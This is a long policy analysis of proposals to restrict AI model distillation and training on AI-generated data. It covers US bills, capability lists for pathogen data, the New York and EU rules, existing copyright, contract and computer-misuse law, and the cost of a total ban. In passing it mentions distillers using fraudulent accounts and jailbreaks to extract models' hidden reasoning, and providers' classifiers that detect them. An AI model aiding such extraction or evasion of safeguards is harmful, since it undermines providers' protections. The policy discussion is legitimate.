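In *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, published in July 2026, Michelle Lopes Maldonado of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, supports the House bill but wants to narrow it. She objects to its reliance on terms of service, which are private contracts that differ between providers, change often and commonly forbid conduct with little or no security risk. She argues that breaching one shouldn't lead to federal sanctions. For example, if the Brazilian group's provider forbade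 only the training of competing models, the grammar tutor might be legal. If the provider later widened the clause, the same project could become a model extraction attack without any vote in Congress.

Maldonado would instead require both intentional account fraud and a systematic effort to extract a model's capabilities. She also wants explicit protection for open-source development, academic research and legitimate security testing. The table applies her test to five cases.

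| Case | Attack under the bills? | Attack under Maldonado's test? |
|---|---|---|
| A Chinese developer collects 2 million coding answers through accounts in false names | Yes | Yes |
| The Brazilian group trains its grammar tutor through a genuine account, against the terms | Yes | No |
| A foreign developer trains a rival model on 50 million answers from a genuine account, against the terms | Yes | No |
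| A foreign company trains on an open-weight model's answers about pathogens | No | No |
| A foreign company trains on a closed US model's answers about pathogens, with permission | No | No |

The best objection to her proposal is the case of the developer with 50 million answers, which took as much as any fraudster but gave its real name. If the law covered only fraud, foreign developers would have a strong incentive to obtain answers this way, perhaps by hiring contractors with genuine accounts in countries where the service is available. The owner could close the accounts and sue for breach of contract, but neither would undo the training. IAPS observes that the Chinese companies named by US developers presumably knew they were breaking the terms. They went ahead because the expected consequences were trivial compared with the value of what they got.

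Supporters of the bills can also point out that the law often enforces private decisions. Trespass, for example, usually depends on whether the owner let someone in, and different owners have different rules. The bills also don't enforce every clause of a provider's terms, since the condition on terms applies only when they specifically ban training.

Another possible reply is that officials would ignore trivial breaches. This is reasonable for the House bill, which would let the president decide whether to impose sanctions. Just Security argues that this discretion also gives the government leverage, because it can withhold sanctions if a company stops. The reply is weaker for the BLADE Act, because once officials had identified the Brazilian group as an attacker, sanctions would be mandatory unless the president certified to Congress that a waiver was in the national interest.

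The more useful half of Maldonado's test is the requirement that extraction be systematic. CNAS already includes scale in its definition, and Kratsios's accusations concern industrial-scale campaigns. Congress could require systematic extraction plus any one of the three existing conditions. That would exempt the grammar tutor but still cover the developer with 50 million answers. Private terms could still trigger the rule, but only for conduct on a scale that could plausibly harm the owner's business.

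Maldonado's safe harbours would need limits too, because a commercial developer could fund a university team to collect the data. A scale requirement suits the investment argument better than the security argument, because a small extraction could still pass on a dangerous skill.

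## The case for restricting the transfer of listed capabilities

A capability rule would permit training on AI-generated data in general but forbid using it to give a model any ability on a published list, such as the ability to provide serious help with biological weapons, chemical weapons or cyberattacks. The argument for this rule is that the danger depends on what the trained model can do. Training a model on two hundred good answers about making a virus more transmissible could lead to more deaths than training it on 50 million answers about spreadsheets, whether or not the developer had permission to collect the answers.

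### Proposals to control dangerous training data

The closest published proposals cover dangerous training data in general, whether a person, a laboratory or a model produced it. Hausenloy, McClements and Thakur want to stop models from acquiring specific dangerous capabilities by regulating everyone who handles the data. They propose mandatory filtering, in which government safety agencies would write the criteria, developers would remove matching material before training, and auditors would check the filters. Data vendors would have to verify the buyers of certain datasets and report them to the government. People who write hazardous documents could also insert canary tokens, unique strings of characters that they register with a regulator. Developers would have to scan their training data for these tokens and drop any document that contained one.

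AI-generated data weakens several of these measures. If a model reads a marked document and explains it in its own words, the explanation normally won't contain the token. Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge a broader problem with their scheme, which is that it relies on data moving from producers to developers, so a developer can bypass it by secretly generating its own data.

The most detailed scheme is for biology. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) sorts data into five Biosecurity Data Levels by how much each type is likely to help an AI model gain dangerous abilities. Level 0, the vast majority of biological data, would have no restrictions. Level 1 covers the general make-up of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. Level 2 covers traits such as the ability to jump between species, in viruses that could cause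 animal pandemics. Level 3 covers transmissibility, virulence and resistance to immunity or treatment in viruses likely to infect people. Level 4 covers variants of potential pandemic viruses that are more transmissible, more virulent or better at evading immunity than known natural strains.

The controls get stricter with each level. At level 1, data providers would log who used the data and watch for unusual downloads. At level 3, researchers would need approval for each use, and would run their code on the data in a secure environment and take away only checked results. An independent Pathogen Data Board would write the rules, and scientists would get guaranteed deadlines for decisions and a right of appeal.

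These levels mainly cover laboratory measurements, but level 1 also includes protein structures that AI models predict from genetic sequences. The scheme therefore already treats one kind of AI-generated data like its laboratory equivalent. It has no level for a chatbot's written advice about an experiment, which a capability rule would also need to cover.

The Board would govern only newly created data, which leaves a large gap. Axios reported in *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) that outsiders can fine-tune released models on hazardous data that is still online. Jassi Pannu, who co-wrote the scheme, told Axios that developers who voluntarily exclude virus data have to guess what to leave out, because they have no expert-backed guidance on which data is risky. An official list would help even developers who already want to be careful.

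Bloomfield and colleagues call their levels preliminary. The researchers assume that a model mostly gains abilities closely related to its data, so experimental results about transmissibility matter more than genetic sequences alone. But some models can already predict from sequences alone how well a virus will reproduce and spread. They write that the levels will need revision if models can generalise that well. A capability rule for AI-generated text would have the same weakness.

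The post *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), by an author at the University of Virginia, examines how the levels would have worked early in that pandemic. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions for any pathogen causing a significant, ongoing outbreak. This exemption would help once officials had recognised the outbreak, but not with earlier research on related viruses.

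### Four ways to write the trigger

Even with an agreed list, the law would have to say what makes a training run illegal. The rule could depend on the content of the data, the model that generated it, the student model's test results or the developer's intent, and each option requires the developer to know something different.

| Trigger | What the developer must know | When |
|---|---|---|
| Content: the data covers listed topics | What every document or answer contains | Before training |
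| Source: a model above a threshold generated the data | Which model wrote each item, and whether it is above the threshold | When acquiring the data |
| Result: the student passes a dangerous-capability test | The student's score, and ideally its score before training on the data | During training and before release |
| Intent: the developer means to transfer a listed ability | Its own purpose | When collecting the data or starting to train |

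A content trigger lets developers check for problems before they spend anything on training, but the topic of a text is a poor guide to what a model learns from it. Suppose a developer wants its chatbot to refuse requests for help with nerve agents, so it has a model write 5,000 such requests, each followed by a refusal. Every example is about chemical weapons, so a rule based on topics would forbid training that makes the chatbot safer. The same rule could miss answers about fermentation or faulty laboratory equipment that never mention weapons but could help someone make one.

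Filters make mistakes too. Suppose a dataset has 1 billion documents, of which 1,000 are dangerous, and a filter catches 95% of the dangerous ones while wrongly flagging 0.1% of the rest. It would remove 950 dangerous documents and about 1 million harmless ones. The developer could easily do without the harmless documents, but 50 dangerous ones would remain. If the law required perfectly clean data, almost every large developer would break it. A content trigger would instead have to require a filter that meets a standard set by regulators.

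This trigger suits structured data best. Bloomfield and colleagues want the Board to define restricted data by pathogen family, the traits an experiment measures and the quantity of data. An inspector can check a table of results against such a definition, but a definition that covers a paragraph of advice is much harder to write.

A source trigger can be applied without reading the data. A developer that prompts a model directly knows which model it used, but may not know whether that model is above the threshold, since owners of closed models often don't publish their training compute. A developer that buys a dataset or collects web pages may not know the source at all. The threshold would also be a rough measure of danger, because it would cover a frontier model's answers about tax law and could miss the outputs of a small model that specialises in viruses. To avoid the rule, a developer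 could pass a large model's skills to a small one and use the small one to write the data. The rule could count the models that the source model learned from, but a customer several steps down the chain would have little chance of tracing them.

A result trigger, which applies when a model's test score passes a set limit, is the closest to the danger. In *AI and biosecurity* (2024), Bloomfield, Pannu and others argued that governments should require tests of advanced biological models for pandemic-level risks before release. The main problem with using such a trigger in a training rule is that the developer learns the score only after training. Suppose the legal limit is 50% on a test of virology skill, and a model scores 41% before training on AI-written answers and 58% afterwards. The developer has broken the rule without being able to predict it, and now has a dangerous model that it must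 delete or guard. Testing at intervals during training would help, because the developer could stop when the score reached 48%.

The cause of a high score is also hard to identify. If the training data included both textbooks and AI-written answers, the developer would need a second training run without the answers to find out which had raised the score. Legislators could ignore the cause and forbid any model above the limit, but that would regulate dangerous models rather than training data. A low score isn't conclusive either. Hausenloy and colleagues note that evaluations generally show the lower bound of a model's capability, so a student that scores 45% might reach 55% with better prompts.

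An intent trigger is the easiest for an honest developer to follow. It would cover a company that asks a model thousands of questions about spreading a pathogen and trains on the answers, and the questions would be strong evidence against the company. But it would miss a careless startup that buys a large mixed dataset and releases a model that turns out to help with cyberattacks. It could also catch people who are trying to reduce the danger. For example, the developers of Evo 2 left the genomes of viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms out of its training data. Several members of the Bloomfield team deliberately fine-tuned the model on human viruses to test its safeguards.

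Officials would often have to infer intent from circumstances, as they would under the BLADE Act. Legislators could instead base the rule on what the developer should have foreseen, but Bloomfield and colleagues criticise this kind of test. Under US policies on hazardous research, scientists assess whether an experiment is "reasonably anticipated" to produce a more infectious pathogen, and Bloomfield and colleagues consider that phrase too vague for consistent decisions. Their own draft levels also use it, though they want the Board to replace it with objective definitions.

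A workable rule would probably use the triggers at different stages. A developer that trained on a strong model's outputs in a listed field would have to filter those outputs before training and test the student model before release. It would face penalties for skipping either step or for knowingly training past the limit. If a well-filtered dataset produced a surprising result, the developer would have to report it and secure the model, but would not face the same penalties.

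### Distillation in New York's RAISE Act

In June 2025, New York's legislature passed the State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), or RAISE Act. The act defined "knowledge distillation" as any supervised learning technique that uses a larger model, or its outputs, to train a smaller model with similar or equivalent capabilities.

The definition extended the act to some cheap but powerful models. A model counted as a frontier model if its training took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of compute. A model distilled from one of these also counted if its own compute cost more than $5 million. The act didn't forbid distillation, but it required large developers to write a safety protocol and keep records of their tests. It also barred them from deploying a frontier model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Critical harm meant at least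 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, for instance through a biological weapon.

The definition would need several changes to work in a capability rule. "Supervised learning" would probably exclude reinforcement learning in which the teacher only grades the student's answers. The definition would also exclude a student as large as its teacher, and outsiders often don't know how large a closed model is. A student that matched its teacher only in virology might not have "similar or equivalent capabilities". A capability rule could drop the size comparison and depend on whether the student gained a listed ability.

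The $5 million minimum is a bigger problem, because it counts only the student's final training run. Fine-tuning on 1,000 worked answers, as in the earlier example, would take 6 × 10^18 FLOP and cost a few dollars. The duties also fell only on developers that had spent more than $100 million on training frontier models, so a company whose only frontier model was a distilled one that cost $6 million would have had no duties. In practice, the clause would mainly have covered small models from companies that were already training very large ones.

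Burgher Gray's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026), a law firm critique, discussed the clause under the heading "The Knowledge Distillation Trap". By then the clause was already being removed. Governor Kathy Hochul had signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing on changes with the legislature. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She had reportedly threatened to veto it or replace the whole text with California's AI safety law, as MultiState wrote in *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

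Hochul signed the amendments on March 27, 2026, and they take effect on January 1, 2027. *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026) repeals the original article and replaces it with one that has no distillation clause. The new article defines a frontier model as any broadly trained, general-purpose model that took more than 10^26 operations to train, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The $6 million distilled model would be far below that threshold.

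The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a U.S. House discussion draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan dated June 2, uses nearly the same definition of a frontier model. The definition mentions neither distillation nor synthetic data. Under the draft, a federal centre would help develop voluntary standards for threats including "model extraction". This provision is closer to an access rule than to a capability rule, and it would not limit anyone's training data.

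Both texts are more useful for writing the list of abilities. New York's amended law covers expert-level help with creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It excludes information that is publicly accessible in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. The federal draft covers help with such weapons only if the help "is not publicly available". If an open-weight model starts giving expert advice on a weapon, that advice is arguably public, so under the federal wording a model trained on it might add no legally relevant danger. New York's wording would be the better one to copy because its exclusion doesn't cover information available only from foundation models.

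### How the EU counts synthetic data

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses a systemic risk. Its provider must notify the European Commission, test the model and reduce the risks. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how to count the compute. They don't bind providers, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them, and it has been able to impose fines since August 2, 2026, according to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026).

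A developer that trains on synthetic data that isn't publicly accessible should count the compute used to generate that data, including the compute for outputs it discarded. If it generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10, it counts the compute for all 100. It doesn't have to count the compute used to generate public synthetic data, which may be impossible to tell apart from other public data. It also doesn't have to count the compute used to train the model that generated the data.

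Whether a model crosses the threshold can depend on how discarded outputs are counted. Suppose a student model with 100 billion parameters trains on 15 trillion tokens, which takes about 9 × 10^24 FLOP by the usual rule of thumb. A teacher model with 200 billion parameters generates 5 trillion tokens for it, and the developer keeps the best 1 trillion.

| What the developer counts | Total FLOP | Above 10^25? |
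|---|---|---|
| Student's training only | 9 × 10^24 | No |
| Plus the 1 trillion tokens it kept | 9.4 × 10^24 | No |
| Plus the 4 trillion tokens it discarded | 1.1 × 10^25 | Yes |

Under the guidelines, the last total applies if the data is private. If the same trillion tokens came from a public dataset, the first total would apply, so a developer might get below the threshold by publishing its synthetic data. The guidelines also allow estimates within a 30% margin of error, which leaves some room for dispute in a case this close.

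The compute threshold would not work as a capability rule, because it counts a token about pathogens the same as one about spreadsheets. If the same teacher wrote 1,000 expert answers on a prohibited subject, each 10,000 tokens long, they would add 4 × 10^18 FLOP, less than a millionth of the threshold. The Commission can also designate a smaller model as posing a systemic risk if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. That could cover a strong distilled student, but might not cover one that was dangerous only in a narrow field.

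The record-keeping is the useful part for a capability rule. Providers should estimate their total compute before pretraining starts and document their assumptions. To do this properly, a developer needs to know which of its private data came from models, roughly how large those models were and how much of their output it discarded. A source trigger would require similar records, so large developers selling in the EU should already have some of them.

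### Five cases under three rules

The table assumes a total ban without exemptions, an access rule that covers breaches of a provider's terms, and a capability rule that applies to everyone.

| Case | Total ban | Access rule | Capability rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A startup rewrites web text with a model | Forbidden | Allowed if the model's terms permit it | Allowed unless the text teaches a listed ability |
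| A university distils an open-weight model | Forbidden | Allowed if it follows the licence | Allowed unless it transfers a listed ability |
| A developer trains a model on its own outputs | Forbidden | Allowed | Depends on the skill it is training |
| A foreign company uses false accounts to collect ordinary coding answers | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed |
| A licensed customer trains on outputs about a prohibited capability | Forbidden | Allowed | Forbidden without special approval |

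The access rule and the capability rule lead to opposite results in the last two cases. A legislature that wants to protect AI companies' investment and stop the spread of weapons skills would therefore need both rules. A total ban would cover both cases, but it would also forbid the other three, which are mostly harmless.

The coding case is less clear than the table suggests. Ordinary programming skill helps a model find security flaws, so 2 million coding answers might push a student model past a legal limit on cyberattack skills even if none mentioned an attack. A content trigger would then allow training that a result trigger would forbid. Cyberattack skills are harder to list than, say, the ability to design more transmissible viruses, because far more of the relevant knowledge has everyday uses.

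A rule that restricts only the "transfer" of listed capabilities could miss those a model learns from data it generates itself. For example, a developer could use reinforcement learning to train a model to break into practice computer systems, rewarding it each time it succeeds. The model could become better at hacking than any existing model, so there would be no teacher from which to transfer the ability. The rule would need the wording "transfer or develop" and a way to approve such training for companies that defend networks.

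Universities might ask for an exemption. The original RAISE Act didn't treat accredited universities as large developers when they were doing academic research. That made sense for a law about paperwork and testing, but a university that published the weights of a dangerous student model would create the same risk as a company that did so. Approving specific projects would be safer than exempting universities altogether. Under the scheme Bloomfield and colleagues propose for pathogen data, approved scientists could train models on the most hazardous data inside a secure environment but couldn't take out the raw weights. Universities could work under a similar arrangement, as could a licensed customer with a good reason to work on a prohibited capability, such as a vaccine developer.

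None of the three rules would apply if a company trained a model on human-written virology papers until it could help make a weapon. One possible reason to single out AI-generated data is that a strong model can write thousands of worked explanations on demand, including steps that published papers leave out, so its outputs may be an especially quick way to pass on a skill. That would justify checking AI-generated data first, but not ignoring the papers. A legislature concerned only with dangerous abilities would do better to restrict training for those abilities, whatever the source of the data.

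## The case against new restrictions

Most people who argue against new restrictions accept that some Chinese developers have abused US models, but they object to treating the training itself as the offence. They think that the law already covers fraud, that AI companies can protect their own services, and that rules on training data would mostly hurt people who had done nothing wrong.

Nathan Lambert, who has worked on the Olmo models, argues against new restrictions in Interconnects' *The distillation panic* (2026). He calls "distillation attacks" a "horrible term" because it associates a standard research method with crime, and he prefers to call the Chinese developers' conduct jailbreaking or abuse. In *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (2026), Sokhansanj wants governments to pursue fraudulent access and to find out how much distillation adds to any danger before restricting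 it further.

### Training on other people's work

US developers train on books, articles and web pages, mostly without the authors' consent. In court they defend this as fair use, the part of US copyright law that allows some copying without permission. Yet their terms forbid customers to train competing models on their models' answers. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2024) observes that companies that scraped other people's content now want to stop others from doing the same to them. Many also claim broad rights over what their customers type. *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI* (Newman and Sawicki, 2026) examined the terms of 86 AI tools and found that the overwhelming majority give the provider a licence to use whatever customers submit, often for almost any purpose.

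In *The AI Model Distillation Paradox*, Klaassen (2026) argues that the US government has also taken inconsistent positions. On September 1, 2026, the Justice Department filed a brief supporting OpenAI against the New York Times and other publishers. According to Klaassen, the department called OpenAI's training "exceedingly transformative" and warned that a duty to license everything would give foreign adversaries an advantage. The three US security agencies issued their warning about Chinese distillation the following week, though they accepted that the technique itself is legitimate (Intelligence Community News, *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns*).

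The usual reply is that the Chinese companies lied to get access. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Reading public web pages doesn't require a false identity, so someone can consistently believe that training on other people's work is fair and that nobody should use fraud to get it. A federal judge made a similar distinction in *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025), holding that training on books was fair use but that keeping pirated copies in a permanent library was not.

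This reply justifies action against fraud, but not a ban on training. The Toronto developer who trains a rival model through a genuine account hasn't deceived anyone. The provider can still object that the developer agreed to its terms, whereas most people who write web pages never made a contract with an AI company. That difference is real, but it mainly reflects the fact that only the companies had lawyers.

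The consistency argument is also limited, because it shows that the developers' two positions are hard to reconcile but not which one they should give up. A novelist who thinks all unlicensed training is wrong could accept the argument and still want restrictions on distillation, as long as training on novels was restricted too.

### What existing law covers

Copyright gives AI companies very little control over their models' answers. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a US appeals court confirmed that a work needs a human author to qualify for copyright, and the Supreme Court has since declined to hear the case. *Stealing the mind of a machine* (Karim, 2026) concludes that training on uncopyrightable outputs doesn't infringe copyright under traditional doctrine. A person who contributes enough to an AI-assisted text can own rights in it, but that person would usually be the customer. Henderson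 and Lemley note that several companies disclaim ownership of outputs or assign their rights to the user.

Recent rulings about training on human work are mixed. A federal judge in California held that Meta's training on authors' books was fair use, and 13 of the authors have asked for permission to appeal, citing divergent rulings, according to Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say*. In 2026 the Third Circuit appeals court ruled against a defunct startup that had used material from the legal database Westlaw to build a competing research tool. This is the closest of these cases to distillation, because the startup trained a rival on the owner's content. But the court stressed that it was not deciding a generative AI case, as Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reported. Westlaw's notes can also qualify for copyright because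 its editors are human. An AI company suing a distiller would probably lose on that question, before the court reached fair use.

Trade secret law protects information that its owner has made reasonable efforts to keep secret, but AI models give ordinary answers to anyone with an account, and the law expressly allows reverse engineering. The best precedent for AI companies is probably *Compulife v. Newman*, in which an appeals court let a claim over the mass scraping of online insurance quotes proceed. Sokhansanj considers it weak because the case also involved a proprietary database and allegations of copied code.

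Sokhansanj accepts that a trade secret claim would be stronger if distillers had obtained nonpublic reasoning, but in July 2026 he saw no evidence of that. Some emerged in October, when Anthropic announced that distillers were extracting 10 to 100 times fewer "reasoning tokens" than before, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026). If those tokens came from reasoning Anthropic had tried to hide, a trade secret claim is more plausible than he suggested. But the courts haven't settled how trade secret law applies to distillation, as Mondaq's *Understanding AI Distillation in the Trade Secret Context* points out.

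The main US law on computer misuse, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, covers people who access a computer without authorization or exceed the access they have. The Supreme Court held in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) that liability depends on whether someone entered a part of the system that was closed to them, not on whether they had a bad purpose. The Toronto developer therefore probably would not violate the Act, but a developer who returned under false names after the provider closed their account might. Sokhansanj compares that second situation to *United States v. Cuomo*, in which an appeals court upheld convictions of people who had entered other people's credentials on a public website to extract protected records.

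### Can a provider enforce its ban on training?

Contract law is the most obvious way to enforce a ban on training, but also the least tested. When Henderson and Lemley wrote in 2024, AI companies had suspended accounts, but none had sued for damages or an injunction over such terms. A company that sued would face several obstacles.

A company suing to enforce its terms would first need a contract with the person it was suing. Courts usually accept a click on "I agree" as forming one, and often just a clear notice. But in *Meta v. Bright Data* (2024), a court rejected Meta's claim against a firm that had scraped public pages without logging in. If a customer posts 10,000 answers online and a stranger trains on them, the terms don't bind the stranger, who never agreed to them.

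Federal copyright law could also override the contract. Congress barred states from creating rights equivalent to copyright, and contracts are a matter of state law. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), an appeals court held that an ordinary contract between two parties doesn't create such a right, because it binds only those who agree to it. Many courts follow that decision. But in 2022 another appeals court rejected a claim by Genius, a song lyrics site, that Google had broken the site's terms by copying its transcriptions. The court treated the claim as an attempt to control copying, which copyright law already governs. The outcome for an AI company could therefore depend on where it sued.

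The company could argue that its term restricts what customers build, not what they copy. That might help against the copyright objection, but it would make the term look more like a ban on competition, which Henderson and Lemley expect courts to be wary of. A company can generally choose its customers, but antitrust courts are more suspicious when it makes them promise not to compete.

The table gives a rough estimate of how a US provider's claims would fare under existing law.

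| Conduct | Copyright | Trade secrets | Computer misuse | Contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training a rival through a genuine account, against the terms | Very weak | Very weak | Weak | Uncertain |
| Returning under false names after the provider closes an account | Very weak | Weak | Plausible | Uncertain |
| Using jailbreaks to extract hidden reasoning | Very weak | Plausible | Uncertain | Uncertain |
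| Training on answers that somebody else posted online | Very weak | Very weak | Very weak | Weak |

Opponents of new restrictions think current law draws the lines roughly where they should be. It is strongest against deception and weakest against learning from answers that anyone can buy. The bills in Congress would change this for foreign developers, who could face federal sanctions for breaking a contract term against training even if a court would have refused to enforce that term.

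But Henderson and Lemley still favor some legal restrictions. They would have statutes, not private terms, separate good uses of AI from bad ones and restrict the bad ones. Their argument counts against an access rule that depends on terms of service, but it is compatible with a capability rule and even gives it some support.

### Leaving it to the companies

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, accepts that distillation is a reasonable public concern but told reporters solving it is ultimately "a technical question". The company looks for customers who score the model's responses, try to extract its reasoning or generate large amounts of synthetic data, according to Semafor's *OpenAI’s Brockman says distillation is a technical problem* (2026). Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that new methods have reduced the amount of data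 that distillers collect by around 90 to 99 percent.

If that figure holds up, it is the best evidence in this debate for waiting, because Anthropic achieved it within months and without a new law. The figure may be too favourable, since a company can easily miss the distillers who hide best, and other developers may not do as well. Anthropic's success also weakens the claim that only sanctions can protect the companies' investment. Brockman gave another reason to doubt that claim when he described OpenAI's chips and data centres as its moat.

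IAPS considers industry defences necessary but insufficient. Even so, two of its three recommendations use powers the government already has. It suggests considering sanctions under a 2022 law on the theft of US intellectual property, and it also points to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations subject to export restrictions. The third recommendation is a set of minimum defensive standards, led by NIST. *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Feldman, 2026) describes a network of resellers who illegally sell access to US models in China, and argues that Washington already has the tools to go after them.

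Lambert expects Chinese companies to keep distilling regardless of US law. He also relays investor Kevin Xu's suggestion that developers who depend on distillation never learn the techniques they would need to take the lead, so cutting them off might make them stronger in the long run. This argument is speculative, and it applies equally to Anthropic's defences, so it isn't a reason to prefer them to a law.

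### Smaller rivals and open models

Sokhansanj worries that new rights over model outputs would concentrate AI development in a few companies with the most computing power and user data. Those companies learned from published research, open-source software and everyone's writing. If they can stop others from learning from their models, newcomers will have to pay for work they could otherwise have skipped.

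The terms that Henderson and Lemley collected show how broad such control could be. OpenAI's ban covered only competing models, but Microsoft's forbade using its AI services to create, train or improve any other AI service, directly or indirectly. Read literally, Microsoft's ban would stop a hospital from using the services' answers to train a small program that sorts its own mail. Meta had a similar ban for Llama 2 but dropped it for Llama 3.1, instead requiring developers to put "Llama" in the names of models they train with it.

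Even well-funded challengers distil their rivals' models. Elon Musk answered "Partly" when asked in court whether his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models. Lambert thinks most startups and research groups with fewer resources have probably done some distillation from Claude, GPT or Gemini.

The BLADE Act would not sanction any of the US companies among them, so the danger to them is less direct. Lambert mainly fears that Congress will make it legally risky to use open-weight models from Chinese developers accused of abuse. US academics and small companies would then lose their main source of open-weight models, and he estimates that replacements would take at least six months to build and win users. By then, many researchers would have moved to closed services or other subjects.

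There is some evidence of that dependence. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* cites figures showing that Chinese Qwen models' share of new open-model adaptations rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026. It adds that Western developers use Chinese models as teachers, as the Olmo team did. Sequoia invests in AI companies, and a count of adaptations doesn't measure their importance. Still, a rule that made these models risky to use would clearly affect many US developers. There is much less evidence that leading companies have deliberately used their terms to shut out rivals. Lambert knows of only one prominent case of a provider restricting corporate accounts before the recent action against Chinese companies.

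### Lawful users who stop anyway

An unclear rule can also deter people it was never meant to cover. Lambert gives the example of a team that uses a GPT model to create some training data for a small tool that turns PDFs into clean text. The team runs a huge number of documents through the tool and trains a new model on the results. It is hard to say whether that final model is "distilled from GPT". A university lawyer facing the threat of sanctions might well tell the team to find another tool.

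The evidence for this effect is indirect. Newman and Sawicki cite research suggesting that contract terms can keep deterring people even after the law has voided the terms. They also cite a study in which only 0.2% of internet users clicked through to the terms, so any deterrence probably affects mainly organisations with lawyers.

The bans in AI companies' terms of service have caused anxiety without stopping much work, though nobody appears to have counted the projects that researchers have already abandoned. Henderson and Lemley describe a "flood" of datasets and models built from outputs despite the bans, including GPT4All. Lambert recalls that open-source developers used to worry deeply about losing access, but the companies rarely enforced the terms. People might react differently to sanctions, which would be a bigger threat than a suspended account.

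Leaving the problem to companies can hurt lawful users too. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) reports that Anthropic's classifiers wrongly flag fewer than 0.1% of cases, but that customers may still have to pay for blocked legitimate requests. If the rate applies to individual requests, a customer who sent 1 million lawful ones could lose up to 1,000. A court or regulator would at least have to give reasons and hear an appeal.

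### Safe harbours

Maldonado's proposed safe harbours, which would protect specified conduct from liability, would help the university team with the PDF tool, but not a startup that only downloads a Chinese open-weight model. To meet Lambert's concern, a law would also have to protect people who use a publicly released model and had no part in how its developer obtained the training data. Supporters of sanctions would object that this protection leaves the copied abilities in circulation.

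Sokhansanj proposes a safe harbour that would let AI companies share information about customers under government guidance or a new statute. One provider might see 40 accounts that share a payment card, while another sees 60 more on the same card, so each sees only part of the network. Competitors who exchange this information risk breaking antitrust law. The guidance could build on an existing exemption for sharing information about cyber threats, which Congress had extended only until September 30, 2026.

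This modest measure would help without restricting anyone's training data, but it could increase the concentration he worries about. Companies that may lawfully discuss which customers look like distillers could also agree to refuse service to a promising rival. The protection should therefore cover evidence of fraud, such as stolen credentials and shared payment cards, but not the mere fact that a customer is building a competing model.

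## What a total ban would cost

A total ban would forbid much training that neither takes anything from a competitor nor teaches a model anything dangerous. Developers could mostly make up for the loss in pretraining by using more human text and more computing power. In post-training, however, they would lose reinforcement learning, which human writing could not fully replace.

### Slower pretraining

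The best evidence on pretraining comes from experiments that train the same kind of model on different mixtures of text. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), Kang, Ardalani and colleagues trained over 1,000 models on web pages, rephrased web pages, AI-written textbooks and combinations of these. In *BeyondWeb* (2025), DatologyAI tested its own rephrasing method on larger models. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, mainly by researchers at the AI company Hugging Face, compares many styles of rephrasing. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) includes a short test in midtraining.

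| Source | Model size (parameters) | Training text | Human text in the comparison | Result with synthetic data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kang and colleagues | Up to 3 billion | Up to 200 billion tokens | Unfiltered web pages | Same loss 5 to 10 times faster with one-third rephrased text |
| *BeyondWeb* | 8 billion | 180 billion tokens | Lightly filtered web pages | 63.7% average accuracy, against 56.6% |
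| *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* | 1.2 billion | 21 billion tokens | Carefully filtered web pages | Average score of 17.2, against 13.8 |
| *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* | 8 billion | 10 billion tokens after pretraining | High-quality web pages | 44.1% average accuracy, against 44.0% |

The advantage of synthetic data seems to shrink as the human text gets better. DatologyAI, which sells data curation, rewrote high-quality pages and compared the result with ordinary pages, so some of its 7-point gain probably came from choosing better pages. The difference disappeared in the midtraining test, where the human and synthetic text came from the same documents. The model's developers chose the human text because it did slightly better on knowledge and mathematics.

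The Hugging Face result is harder to dismiss because the human text was good, though some of the gain may come from the synthetic text resembling the tests. Rewriting pages as tables with a question and answer added almost 19 points on one reading test but lowered the score on a common-sense test.

Developers would still need human text without a ban. Kang and colleagues found that training on rephrased text alone was no faster than training on web pages, and that the best share of rephrased text was usually about 30%. AI-written textbooks alone did notably worse. *It's All Training* offers a partial counterexample, a synthetic dataset called SYNTH that was generated from only 50,000 Wikipedia articles. A 600-million-parameter model trained on it beat a Google model at calling tools, although the Google model was less than half the size. In the Hugging Face comparison, a dataset of the same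 name scored 10.0, well below the 13.8 for good web pages.

A ban could also leave developers short of text. DatologyAI's model needed only 23 billion tokens to match what 180 billion tokens of ordinary web pages achieved. A developer that lost this whole advantage would need almost eight times as much computation and, unless it repeated pages, almost eight times as much text. That is manageable for a small model, but Trinity Large trained on 17 trillion tokens, according to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report*, and there may not be eight times as much good human text. *The Urgency of Standards for Synthetic Data* (Momha, 2026) cites a forecast that language models will exhaust the human text on the internet between 2026 and 2032.

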